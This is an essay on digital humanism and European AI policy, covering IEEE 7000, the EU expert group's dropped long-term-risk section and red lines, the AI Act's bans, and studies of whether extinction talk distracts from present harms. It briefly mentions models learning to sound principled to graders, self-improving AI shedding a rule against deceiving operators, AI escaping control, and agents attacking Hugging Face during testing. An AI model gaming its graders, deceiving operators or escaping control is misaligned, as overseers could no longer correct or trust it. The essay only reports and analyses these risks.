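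Current alignment methods have weakened the objection further. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that people weigh many kinds of reasons, such as promises, requests and the special duties of a parent or teacher, which no single formula can capture. One of their examples is a teacher in a burning school who must get her class out while her own child is in the next room. A language model trained on written principles has no table of values for this situation, and if asked about it, will usually discuss how the two duties conflict. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would call this a simulation of moral judgement, but it is no longer the simple calculation they criticised.

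The optimisation now happens mostly during training, where developers still raise a score. A model that learns to sound principled to its graders could score as well as one that applies the principles consistently. The two authors partly anticipated this, noting that when software learns from examples, people still choose the examples and decide which answers count as correct.

### Values worked out during design

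Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna), thinks designers should settle these questions separately for each system. She led the five-year project that developed IEEE 7000, a standard for ethical engineering. The working group answered more than a thousand comments before the seventh draft won approval on 16 June 2021, according to Technology and Society. IEEE 7000 has since become an international standard, and WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* presents it as part of the movement.

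Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, argues that short lists of principles make designers overlook what matters in a particular case. One of her examples is how two voice assistants replied in 2017 to a user who said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa said it wished it had arms to give a hug, while the Russian assistant Yandex answered that nobody had said life was fun. The first reply encourages closeness and the second toughness. Neither value appears on the usual lists, although a child might grow up with either assistant.

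Her method starts with the project team and representatives of the people a system will affect. They ask what good and harm the system could do, how it might change people's character over time, and which of their own principles they want to preserve. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and Kant's ethics of duty. The group then sorts the answers into clusters, ranks them, checks the ranking against the law and human rights, and turns the values into requirements for the engineers. For a Viennese telemedicine company, students identified 54 possible violations of values and 63 values the service could promote. If the harms outweigh the benefits, the company should not build the system.

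Spiekermann tested the idea with students who were designing a location-tracking app for elderly shoppers. Those who began with a list of values named privacy as the main issue. Others visited the shop without a list and learned that customers mainly wanted help and would share their location to get it. The second group had also talked to customers, so the comparison doesn't show that the list itself caused the difference. The visit showed the designers what the app was for, but it didn't change which value came first, because the legal check would move privacy back above help.

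In the city's case, designers would talk to tenants and caseworkers before choosing any measure of success. They might learn that most people ask for money only after their landlord has gone to court. An early warning could then prevent more evictions than a better ranking, and the city would not have to grade anyone. The method works best for a system like this, which has one purpose and users whom designers can find.

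The process is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody could assemble representatives of everyone affected by a system that may both write code and advise a ministry. The organisation's executives also help to rank the values and decide whether to go ahead, so affected people have a say but cannot veto the decision.

Digital humanists therefore also rely on politics. TU Wien's plain-language version of the Vienna Manifesto calls for broad public involvement, "not only experts in labs or boardrooms". For the rent fund, this would mean the city council debates and publishes the order of priority, and officials change the software when voters elect a different council. The council could still vote for discriminatory priorities, so tenants would also need rights.

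### Superintelligence as a choice

The movement makes the same demand about the direction of technology as a whole. *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025* (2025), by the organisers of its 2025 conference, firmly rejects "technological determinism" and calls for the co-evolution of digital technologies and society's basic institutions. In the 2019 manifesto, co-evolution mainly described how people and machines change each other. By 2025 it had become a goal, with courts, parliaments and schools meant to develop along with the technology instead of adapting to it afterwards.

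Prem says that technology "is not a destiny" and that democratic institutions, rather than companies or markets, should make the rules. Edward Lee argues that technology evolves without anyone in charge. Prem replies that Lee is probably right that people do not control every aspect of it, but that this does not mean they have no control. Lee compares technology to nature, and Prem points out that people have shaped nature through farming and breeding without fully controlling how it evolves. Metakides, in the 2025 slides *Enlightened Society*, asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are false prophets, and tells the audience not to be manipulated into believing that there is no choice.

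Digital humanists, like the safety researchers who want to stop the development of superintelligence, treat building it as a choice. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in January 2026 for keeping AI centred on humans rather than pursuing superintelligence for its own sake, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. This resembles Prem's position, but Aguirre wants governments to prevent superintelligence because he thinks companies may soon be able to build it, while Prem reports that digital humanists find the prospect improbable. They are therefore unlikely to put much effort into prohibiting it.

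Many others in the debate assume such systems will arrive, though not all of them welcome it. Anthropic has long justified its work by arguing that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Even discussions of digital humanism sometimes start from this assumption. Digital Watch summarised a session in which speakers treated superintelligence by 2027 as the next step and focused on how to prepare.

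Anthropic's argument may be right for Anthropic. If one company stopped, its competitors would probably continue, so stopping alone would achieve little. But governments acting together could change what all the companies do, so "regardless" is false for them. Europe has precedents for this. The expert group's draft refers to the 1997 Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, and a year later the Council of Europe added a protocol that bans human cloning. However, cloning people promised little profit and no military advantage, while a ban on superintelligence would need the agreement of governments and companies that expect a great deal of both.

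### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman" in this debate. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recounts challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who warns of losing control to superhuman AI, at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In her view, the word reduces people to the abilities in which machines can outdo them, and so devalues human agency whether the speaker is hopeful or afraid.

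Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governments urgently need to control it. Her criticism of the word "superhuman" therefore doesn't weaken his warning. In the safety literature, the word refers to performance at tasks, and a chess program can be superhuman at chess without being more than human. But definitions influence what people value. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work", which leaves out most of what parents and friends do for each other. Software in a benefits office might process forms a thousand times faster than any caseworker. Managers who measured the job by forms would conclude that they no longer need caseworkers, even though caseworkers can also notice that an applicant is afraid to go home.

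A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers would also find it hard to take decision-making back from software, because nobody would be left to take over. A pilot, by contrast, can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane. Floridi and colleagues warned in 2018 that people who delegate the wrong tasks to AI may become less able to monitor it and correct its errors, and that harms could become entrenched as they delegate more. Software that decides every application in a country, year after year, in effect determines who gets help from the state, even if no parliament voted to give it that power.

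## Why was long-term risk removed from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines?

The expert group cut most of what it had written about long-term risk because many members thought the dangers unrealistic and some feared that discussing them would make the guidelines look foolish. This explanation fits participants' accounts better than industry pressure does. Company representatives had more to do with the removal of the "red lines", a list of things nobody should ever do with AI. A short passage on long-term risk remained at the back of the document.

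### Who sat in the group

In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. In *No red lines*, published in English by AlgorithmWatch, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry members, exactly half the group, by including lobbying associations. Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM all had people in the group. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the lobby group DigitalEurope, and by the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

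The members held nearly the full range of views on long-term risk. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, had co-founded two organisations that study or campaign against existential risk. Thomas Metzinger, who represented the European University Association, worried about superintelligence and machine suffering. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi were sceptical about long-term risk.

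The group had nine months to write the guidelines. Under its rules, it had to seek consensus before adopting a document and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and could publish a dissent instead.

### Section 5.5 of the draft

The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ended its chapter on ethical principles with a list of critical concerns. The last of these, section 5.5, was titled "Potential longer-term concerns". It opened with a note that the section had been "highly controversial" among the members, who had not agreed on how far the issues in it raised concerns.

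The section is a single paragraph. It starts from the premise that all current AI works in one domain and needs trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely. Looking further ahead, the group wrote, one can identify concerns that are speculative by nature. Their probability might be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high. It gave three examples and explained each in a footnote:

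- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI that has experiences. Science has no accepted theory of consciousness, but if engineers managed to build it they might create a great deal of suffering, and people might have to grant some machines rights. The footnote adds that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were openly trying.
- **Artificial moral agents**, meaning systems that reach moral judgements by themselves and act on them. These could make it harder to keep responsibility with people.
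- **Unsupervised, recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence**, meaning a general AI that develops a more powerful successor, which may then do the same.

The group came closest to the arguments of AI safety researchers in footnote 20, on self-improving AI. It warned that such a system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee "goal-permanence", the survival of the original aims through each round of redesign. If a rule such as "never deceive your operators" has a 95% chance of surviving each redesign intact, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

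The worry in footnote 20 is narrower than that of Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, in which a system can pursue the wrong objective from the start without ever improving itself. The footnote places the failure later and says the problem does not yet apply to current systems, although the boat-racing program of 2016 had already failed in the way Bostrom and Russell describe. The draft comes closer to their concern in its discussion of human oversight, which asks developers to ensure that systems "continue to behave as intended" when they get less feedback.

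Grouping the three examples also made them easy to dismiss together. Anyone who believes, as Julian Nida-Rümelin does, that computers cannot have minds will reject the possibility of conscious machines and artificial moral agents. They may then dismiss self-improving AI as well, although it doesn't require a mind or a conscience.

Section 5.5 made modest proposals and would not have forbidden anything. The group wanted to keep the three areas under consideration and to invest in reducing the uncertainty about "black swans", which footnote 21 describes as events so rare that scientific methods cannot compute their probability.

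### What survived in April 2019

The public consultation on the draft did not help settle the argument. Nathalie Smuha, the group's coordinator, writes that the commenters contradicted one another most blatantly on artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, where the members also disagreed. According to Smuha, no other point caused so much discussion, and the group was still debating it in the last hour of its last meeting before adoption, held on 18 and 19 March.

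The final guidelines still contain a paragraph headed "Potential longer-term concerns", but it is outside the chapter on principles, among the examples at the end of the document. The main text no longer names any specific danger. One footnote says that some consider general, conscious, moral, superintelligent or "transformative" AI to be possible long-term concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic". The footnotes about suffering, responsibility and alignment are gone, and the group called for "regular assessments of these topics" instead of investment in reducing uncertainty.

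The final guidelines still include a paragraph advising readers to keep rare, high-impact events in mind, so Klöver and Fanta overstated the cut when they reported that the section had disappeared completely except for a hint in a footnote. But the paragraph doesn't explain what could go wrong or why, which the December draft had at least begun to do.

### Doubt, embarrassment and the need to agree

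Three accounts of the removal differ in important ways. Smuha writes, without naming anyone, that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks in general. They disagreed about whether these particular possibilities were among those risks, and the divisions often did not match the groups that members came from.

Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns about long-term risk stayed in the document. Their article draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members, but it doesn't identify who described the threats and includes no comment from Dignum or Floridi. Dignum's and Floridi's later writing makes it plausible that they objected, but doesn't confirm that either threatened to leave. Neither Smuha nor the member quoted next mentions such a threat.

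The bluntest account comes from another member of the group, who signed only with an initial when writing in October 2022 on an Italian mailing list run by Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin. According to this member, Metzinger had proposed red lines on superintelligence and conscious machines, and the group had written two pages about them. Nearly everyone found the subject about as credible as chemtrails, the conspiracy theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. Including the pages would have lent the subject dignity, but omitting them would have invited the criticism that the group had ignored fundamental questions about humanity's future. With only a couple of members dissenting, the group replaced the pages with a footnote. Its first version called the ideas "science fiction", and the member spent a Saturday morning consulting colleagues to change this to "unrealistic".

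The member plainly dislikes Metzinger, saying he came to few meetings and once brought a film crew, and the message was written more than three years after the events. "Nearly everyone" is also hard to reconcile with Smuha's account of a debate that lasted until the final hour, unless a small minority was very persistent. Still, the story about the wording is specific, matches the published footnote, and does not flatter the person telling it.

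All three accounts support scientific doubt as a motive. But "unrealistic" is not an adequate answer to section 5.5, because the draft had already conceded that the probability might be very low and argued that the possible harm justified some research anyway. Metzinger likewise told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but should not be ignored. To refute this, a sceptic would have to show that the probability was too low to justify even a small research budget, or that the attention would come at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. The footnote makes neither argument. Both sides assumed that the probability was low, and that assumption has held up worst. Less than four years later, ChatGPT could write program code, explain a contract and draft a letter of condolence, without engineers specifying a target for each.

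So many people cared about the wording of one footnote because they feared embarrassment. The guidelines were voluntary, so they depended entirely on persuading companies and officials, and a civil servant who read about conscious machines a page after face recognition might have taken neither seriously. That was a reasonable tactical concern, but it meant that topics got space according to their reputation, and in 2019 long-term AI risk was seen as science fiction.

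The consensus rule probably protected the passage more than it damaged it. If the member's recollection is roughly right, a simple majority could have deleted the whole section. Because everybody had to be able to sign, the group kept a paragraph for the few who cared about long-term risk and added a footnote recording the others' disbelief. The same rule would have given considerable power to anyone who threatened to leave.

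Every member, including Tallinn, signed the guidelines, and no one wrote a dissent. Another participant in the Italian discussion recalled a fellow expert pointing this out on social media after Metzinger criticised the result. When the guidelines came out, CSER, the Cambridge centre Tallinn had co-founded, published a short notice that listed the seven requirements and reported a warm reception but did not mention the long-term passage.

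Commercial interest is the explanation with the least evidence. The research proposed in Section 5.5 would have cost companies nothing. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about existential risk, nevertheless connects commercial interest with the removal. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a blog post from the day after the guidelines were published, he says that he and Metzinger worked together on text towards the end of the process, none of which reached the final version. He shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees that industry uses ethical debates to buy time, but he doesn't say that industry members struck out the text on long-term risk.

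AlgorithmWatch later suspected the opposite, that talk of extinction suits companies. Both suspicions can be true, because talk of distant danger suits a company while it draws attention away from regulation, but not once it leads to binding duties.

### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed machine-learning systems for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting the red lines. After several workshops they had a list that, according to Klöver and Fanta, included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In an opinion article for the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger named autonomous weapons, state scoring, and the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control, which the journalists do not mention.

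According to his article, Ala-Pietilä first asked him "in a gentle voice" whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, together with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on deleting the words "red lines" as well. Pachl gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, as the main force behind the deletion. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. These accounts of industry pressure, from two people at different organisations, are stronger evidence than any for a commercial motive in the argument over section 5.5.

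Much of this softening must have happened before the public saw a draft, because the December version already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and hedged text. The group wrote that scoring citizens' moral character on a large scale endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" when it is disproportionate or breaches fundamental rights. On autonomous weapons, it supported the European Parliament's call for a common legally binding position, but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

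Metzinger also wrote that three red lines had disappeared and that the group had watered down the rest. The two published versions do not directly show any red lines disappearing, since all five concerns in the December draft have a counterpart in the final one. He may have meant items from earlier, unpublished lists, or the three long-term examples that ended up in a footnote.

Members could have had good reasons for resisting some of the proposed red lines, but those reasons justify better wording and do not explain why the group needed to delete the whole category. A red line bans a use whatever its benefits, and several of the proposals covered uses that most people accept, such as schools grading pupils and banks checking identities to stop money laundering. The line against AI that people cannot understand and control would have been especially hard to draft. Nobody fully understands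 how a large neural network reaches its outputs, so a literal reading might have outlawed the software that Zalando uses to recommend shoes.

The final guidelines keep a general stopping rule. As Smuha points out, they treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and state that a system should not go ahead in its planned form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But they do not list cases where no such trade-off exists, and the organisation that wants to build the system makes that judgement itself.

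In June 2019, less than three months later, the same 52 experts published policy recommendations that asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI and to explore binding rules for the other critical concerns. The share of industry members was unchanged, but perhaps companies minded a ban addressed to governments less than a list of prohibitions addressed to them.

### The charge of "ethics washing"

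On 19 March 2019, the second day of the group's last meeting before adoption, the European Parliament held the event for which Metzinger had prepared his slides. In them, he defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. The German researcher Ben Wagner had already used the term in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, an essay that Smuha dates to 2018. Metzinger applied it to a process he was part of. He calls the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and "short-sighted", and lists artificial general intelligence among the unsolved issues.

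In passages reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, his newspaper article, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, and a dishonest government with robust AI would be dishonest more effectively. He saw the phrase as a way to develop future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, with nothing comparable in the United States or China. Ten days after publication, he told Times Higher Education (*Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, 2019) that universities should take the debate away from industry.

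Others made parts of the same criticism in milder terms. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* supported the guidelines only as a first step. Molavi (2019), in a law journal, questioned the group's diversity and argued for effective red lines.

Smuha, writing in her own name, replied that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so the group was not to blame for their lack of legal force. After commenters raised the same worry about the draft, the group set up a small legal team to remove any suggestion that ethics could replace law. Nobody had declared a pause on new legislation, and the companion recommendations asked for binding duties on systems that can significantly affect people's lives. In response to the charge of "conceptual nonsense", she noted that the final text applies "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself.

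Floridi did not answer Metzinger directly, but he was aware of the danger. In a 2019 article on how organisations misuse digital ethics, he described "ethics lobbying", the use of ethics to delay, weaken or avoid necessary legislation. This is nearly the same as Metzinger's definition, although Floridi did not apply it to the group.

The charge was mostly wrong as a prediction. The Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, even thought the White Paper came out too soon. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results and that members had learned of the paper from the press. The White Paper left out autonomous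 weapons, and they concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They praised its plan to check AI products before sale, but warned that limiting the checks to "high-risk" sectors could turn into a Trojan horse, because anything without that label would be sold unexamined and might do harm in unexpected ways.

The charge is better supported for the months in between. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, a delay that suited DigitalEurope. Metzinger later sounded more favourable. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics, he called the basic European idea exactly right. He described it as offering ethically trustworthy technology as a selling point against American and Chinese products, which is close to the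 marketing he had mocked two years earlier.

### What came back in Article 5

In January 2021, EDRi and some sixty other digital-rights organisations took up the phrase that the expert group had dropped, asking the Commission to put "red lines" into its coming proposal. Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (IDPC, 2025).

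| What Metzinger and others wanted to rule out | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens by the state | Article 5 bans it, for companies too, if a score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Automatic identification by face recognition | Article 5 bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
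| AI that hides what it is | No ban, but developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine |
| Autonomous weapons | The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes |
| AI that people can no longer understand and control | No ban, but high-risk systems need human oversight |
| Superintelligence and conscious machines | No ban |

The group's critics can point to the first two rows. Lawmakers found workable wording for bans on practices that the guidelines had only called concerns, so these subjects were not too complicated to prohibit. Article 5 also covers practices that the December draft barely addressed, including exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour and inferring employees' emotions at work.

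The wording is still contentious. The Commission issued its guidelines on the prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The European Commission (2025) also published a report by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, which found that respondents to the Commission's consultation were particularly concerned about the rules on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and social scoring, and wanted clearer guidance. CEPS warned that the responses might not fully represent the people most affected by AI, a complaint similar to Pachl's in 2019.

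Article 5 bans only uses of AI in which an identifiable organisation does something to identifiable people. As the bottom rows show, Metzinger's other proposals concern properties of the system itself: whether people can control it, whether it improves itself and whether it feels anything. A regulator can read a city's files to establish that the city scores its residents. To enforce a ban on uncontrollable AI, the regulator would need a test for controllability that worked before anybody lost control. The AI Act therefore addresses long-term danger by requiring the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission must also review the Article 5 list every year, so lawmakers could still add a ban based on a system's properties if somebody found a way to write it.

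## How did they answer the warnings of human extinction?

The digital humanists answered the warnings of 2023 by arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing to democracy. Survey experiments have since found little sign of such distraction among the public, but they did not cover parliaments or research budgets. The movements have also split. Erich Prem still doubts that extinction is a realistic danger, while Hannes Werthner, the Vienna Manifesto's first-named author, has signed an appeal that warns of losing control of AI.

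### Open letters and Vienna statements

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. Elon Musk signed it, according to careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). The letter asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but also whether machines should flood the media with propaganda, and said that unelected technology leaders must not decide such questions.

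The same month, the Digital Humanism Initiative (2023), the network behind the Vienna Manifesto, published a statement on ChatGPT that mentions neither the letter nor extinction. It describes the public as subjects of a "huge ongoing field experiment" to which nobody consented. The digital humanists expected scam emails on an industrial scale, automated fake news and customised malware, and worried that pupils who relied on chatbots would not learn to think. Most of all, they feared concentrated power. They wrote that nobody can build such a system in a garage and universities can no longer keep up, so a few companies decide where AI research goes. They wanted AI to be a public good under democratic government.

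The statement comes closest to AI safety where it says that models might inadvertently cause "dramatic accidents", though the Vienna group's concern was that nobody could be held responsible for them. The statement also describes the models as unable to reason, a judgement that dated quickly. Three years later, agents built on such models planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures. The center kept it short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it.

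The digital humanists responded after a summit on AI and democracy in Vienna. More than 50 experts met there on 3 and 4 July 2023, according to *Digital Humanism Summit 2023* (2023), a notice from the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM), a co-organiser. The closing statement, which the Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) presented the next day, opens by saying that concern about generative AI as an existential threat "should not distract us from the immediate dangers at hand". It describes the imminent problem as the threat to personal and political freedom, "not super intelligent robots taking over the world".

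The summit's participants expected forged videos to become so common that voters would stop believing anything, whereas many people fear that voters will believe a particular lie. The participants called this loss of belief the "radical loss of a common world". For example, if a recording shows a mayor accepting a bribe and voters have already seen dozens of convincing forgeries, the mayor can dismiss it as another one. People who distrust both the newspapers and the courts will then have no way to find out whether it is real. The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage that liars gain this way the "liar's dividend".

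The phrase "common world" comes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom the statement doesn't name. She argued in 1951 that isolated people who can no longer tell fact from fiction are easily drawn to ideologies that explain everything. The July text describes the same sequence, in which doubt leads to isolation and fear, and then to "coherent ideological fictions".

The participants wanted governments to discuss democracy and the power of technology companies at any meeting on regulating AI. They called for removing or reforming the legal shields that protect large companies from liability for content, such as Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act, and they promised to organise citizens' assemblies. These measures would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control. But the participants also said governments should address "the full range of AI challenges",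 so they were ranking the dangers and had not ruled out extinction.

Their own warning about the loss of a common world was also a forecast. The statement named coming elections in the United States, South Africa, Taiwan and the European Union, all of which took place in 2024. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London studied that year's elections and found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed a result, though they lacked the data to be sure. Trust may take longer than one election cycle to erode. But nobody can measure the probability of losing a common world, and Virginia Dignum and AlgorithmWatch raise the same objection to estimates of extinction.

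### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The July statement claims that extinction fears distract people but offers no evidence for it. Many others were making the same claim. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply in a scientific journal, objects that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to pay attention to extinction, but it doesn't settle whether doing so takes attention away from other things.

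Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

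Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, about the same as one reader in four moving up a point.

If the distraction claim were right, the same readers should have become less worried about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms changed. The last column gives the P value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. About three of them would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values for the number of tests.

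| What participants rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
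| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly misses statistical significance and is what the distraction claim predicts. It did not recur in the third study, where more participants were each asked about every harm rather than one picked at random. Judging by its P value, the third study is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. So if extinction headlines do make immediate harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

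In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the *impact* of the two about equally. Either they did not think through what a catastrophe would mean, or they could not express it on a scale that stops at 10.

The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers on an online platform, none from continental Europe, who answered after reading a few headlines, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger as serious. The first two studies included rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of distraction on the ratings. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can worry about two dangers at once, a parliamentary committee with 40 hours for AI has to divide that time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age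 of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly notes that the results count against distraction among individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation close to the liberal Free Democrats, makes the stronger, institutional version of the distraction claim in *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that the extinction debate did not arise organically. Billionaires connected with effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have put hundreds of millions of dollars into research on existential risk, and the foundation says this money influenced research, public debate and legislation while distracting from bias and data protection.

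The money probably did influence the debate. But to show that concern about extinction distracted from bias and data protection, the foundation would need evidence that the same money, or the same officials' time, would otherwise have gone to those issues. Donors who worry about extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead. Tallinn's wealth also did not save the passage on long-term risk when he sat on the Commission's expert group.

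The foundation's own account of 2025 also fits poorly with its argument. Governments held a summit on AI safety in Britain in 2023, but the Paris summit of early 2025 focused on action and investment. If fear of extinction had been holding back protection against present harms, that protection should have grown stronger as the fear faded. Instead, the foundation reports, the Commission promised to look for AI rules it could relax. Competition with the United States and China explains much of that, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that both kinds of protection can weaken at the same time.

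### The sceptics in 2026

The warnings became louder in autumn 2026. In *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?*, written for the German broadcaster n-tv, Stoppel (2026) asked why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, of all people, were warning of the end of the world, and reported that critics suspect a calculated move. n-tv called this "doom trolling" in the headline.

The Austrian outlet JETZT interviewed Prem for *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* ("Forget your job, AI is supposedly endangering humanity"), published on 23 September 2026. He questions whether extinction is currently realistic and whether it is the most pressing problem with AI. He points to the steering of opinion on social networks, recommendation systems and the monopolies that come with them, which he says society has not dealt with adequately.

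These are two separate doubts, because a danger can be unlikely this year and still be urgent if preparing for it takes ten years. His list is almost the same as the one in the 2019 Vienna Manifesto, even though JETZT introduced the interview with the summer's news of models acting on their own in tests. This could be read as a refusal to update his views, or as a reminder that the problems of 2019 are still there.

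The more consequential disagreement is about what governments can regulate. Prem thinks they can realistically control how people use AI, but that controlling AI research and development would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Rules on use would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in OpenAI's own testing. Austria's government wants more than Prem considers feasible. According to JETZT, it belongs to a group of states demanding that independent experts examine new models before release, that governments tell each other about serious incidents, and that an international body be able to carry out inspections and call emergency meetings if AI systems pass certain performance limits.

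Prem explains that inspectors can count a country's missiles, but what makes a weapon autonomous is its software, which armies keep secret. A ban on superintelligence would raise the same problem, but it may be easier to solve there because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than software.

Three researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) responded similarly. The academy's article *KI* asks whether the apocalypse is perhaps not coming after all. In it, the researchers respond to warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by discussing present dangers and what is already at stake.

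Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist and theologian at the University of Lucerne, is more hostile to the companies, and thinks they spread doomsday scenarios because it suits their business. Kromp (2026), in *Peter G. Kirchschläger*, interviewed him for the Austrian magazine *News* about his new book, which warns that technology companies want to control humanity. He says "digital systems" instead of "artificial intelligence" because the systems have no social, moral or emotional intelligence. He says a few American and Chinese corporations have taken technological progress hostage and are exploiting the rest of humanity for profit and power. He also says politicians face the threat that search engines, social media and chatbots will make them less visible before the next election.

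AlgorithmWatch has voiced a similar suspicion. But the Naumann Foundation notes that in 2025 the big AI companies argued against regulation, saying that democracies had to beat China. A theory that attributes both the warnings and the lobbying to self-interest is hard to test, and it leaves open whether the warnings are true. It is sensible to discount what company heads say and listen to people with less to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

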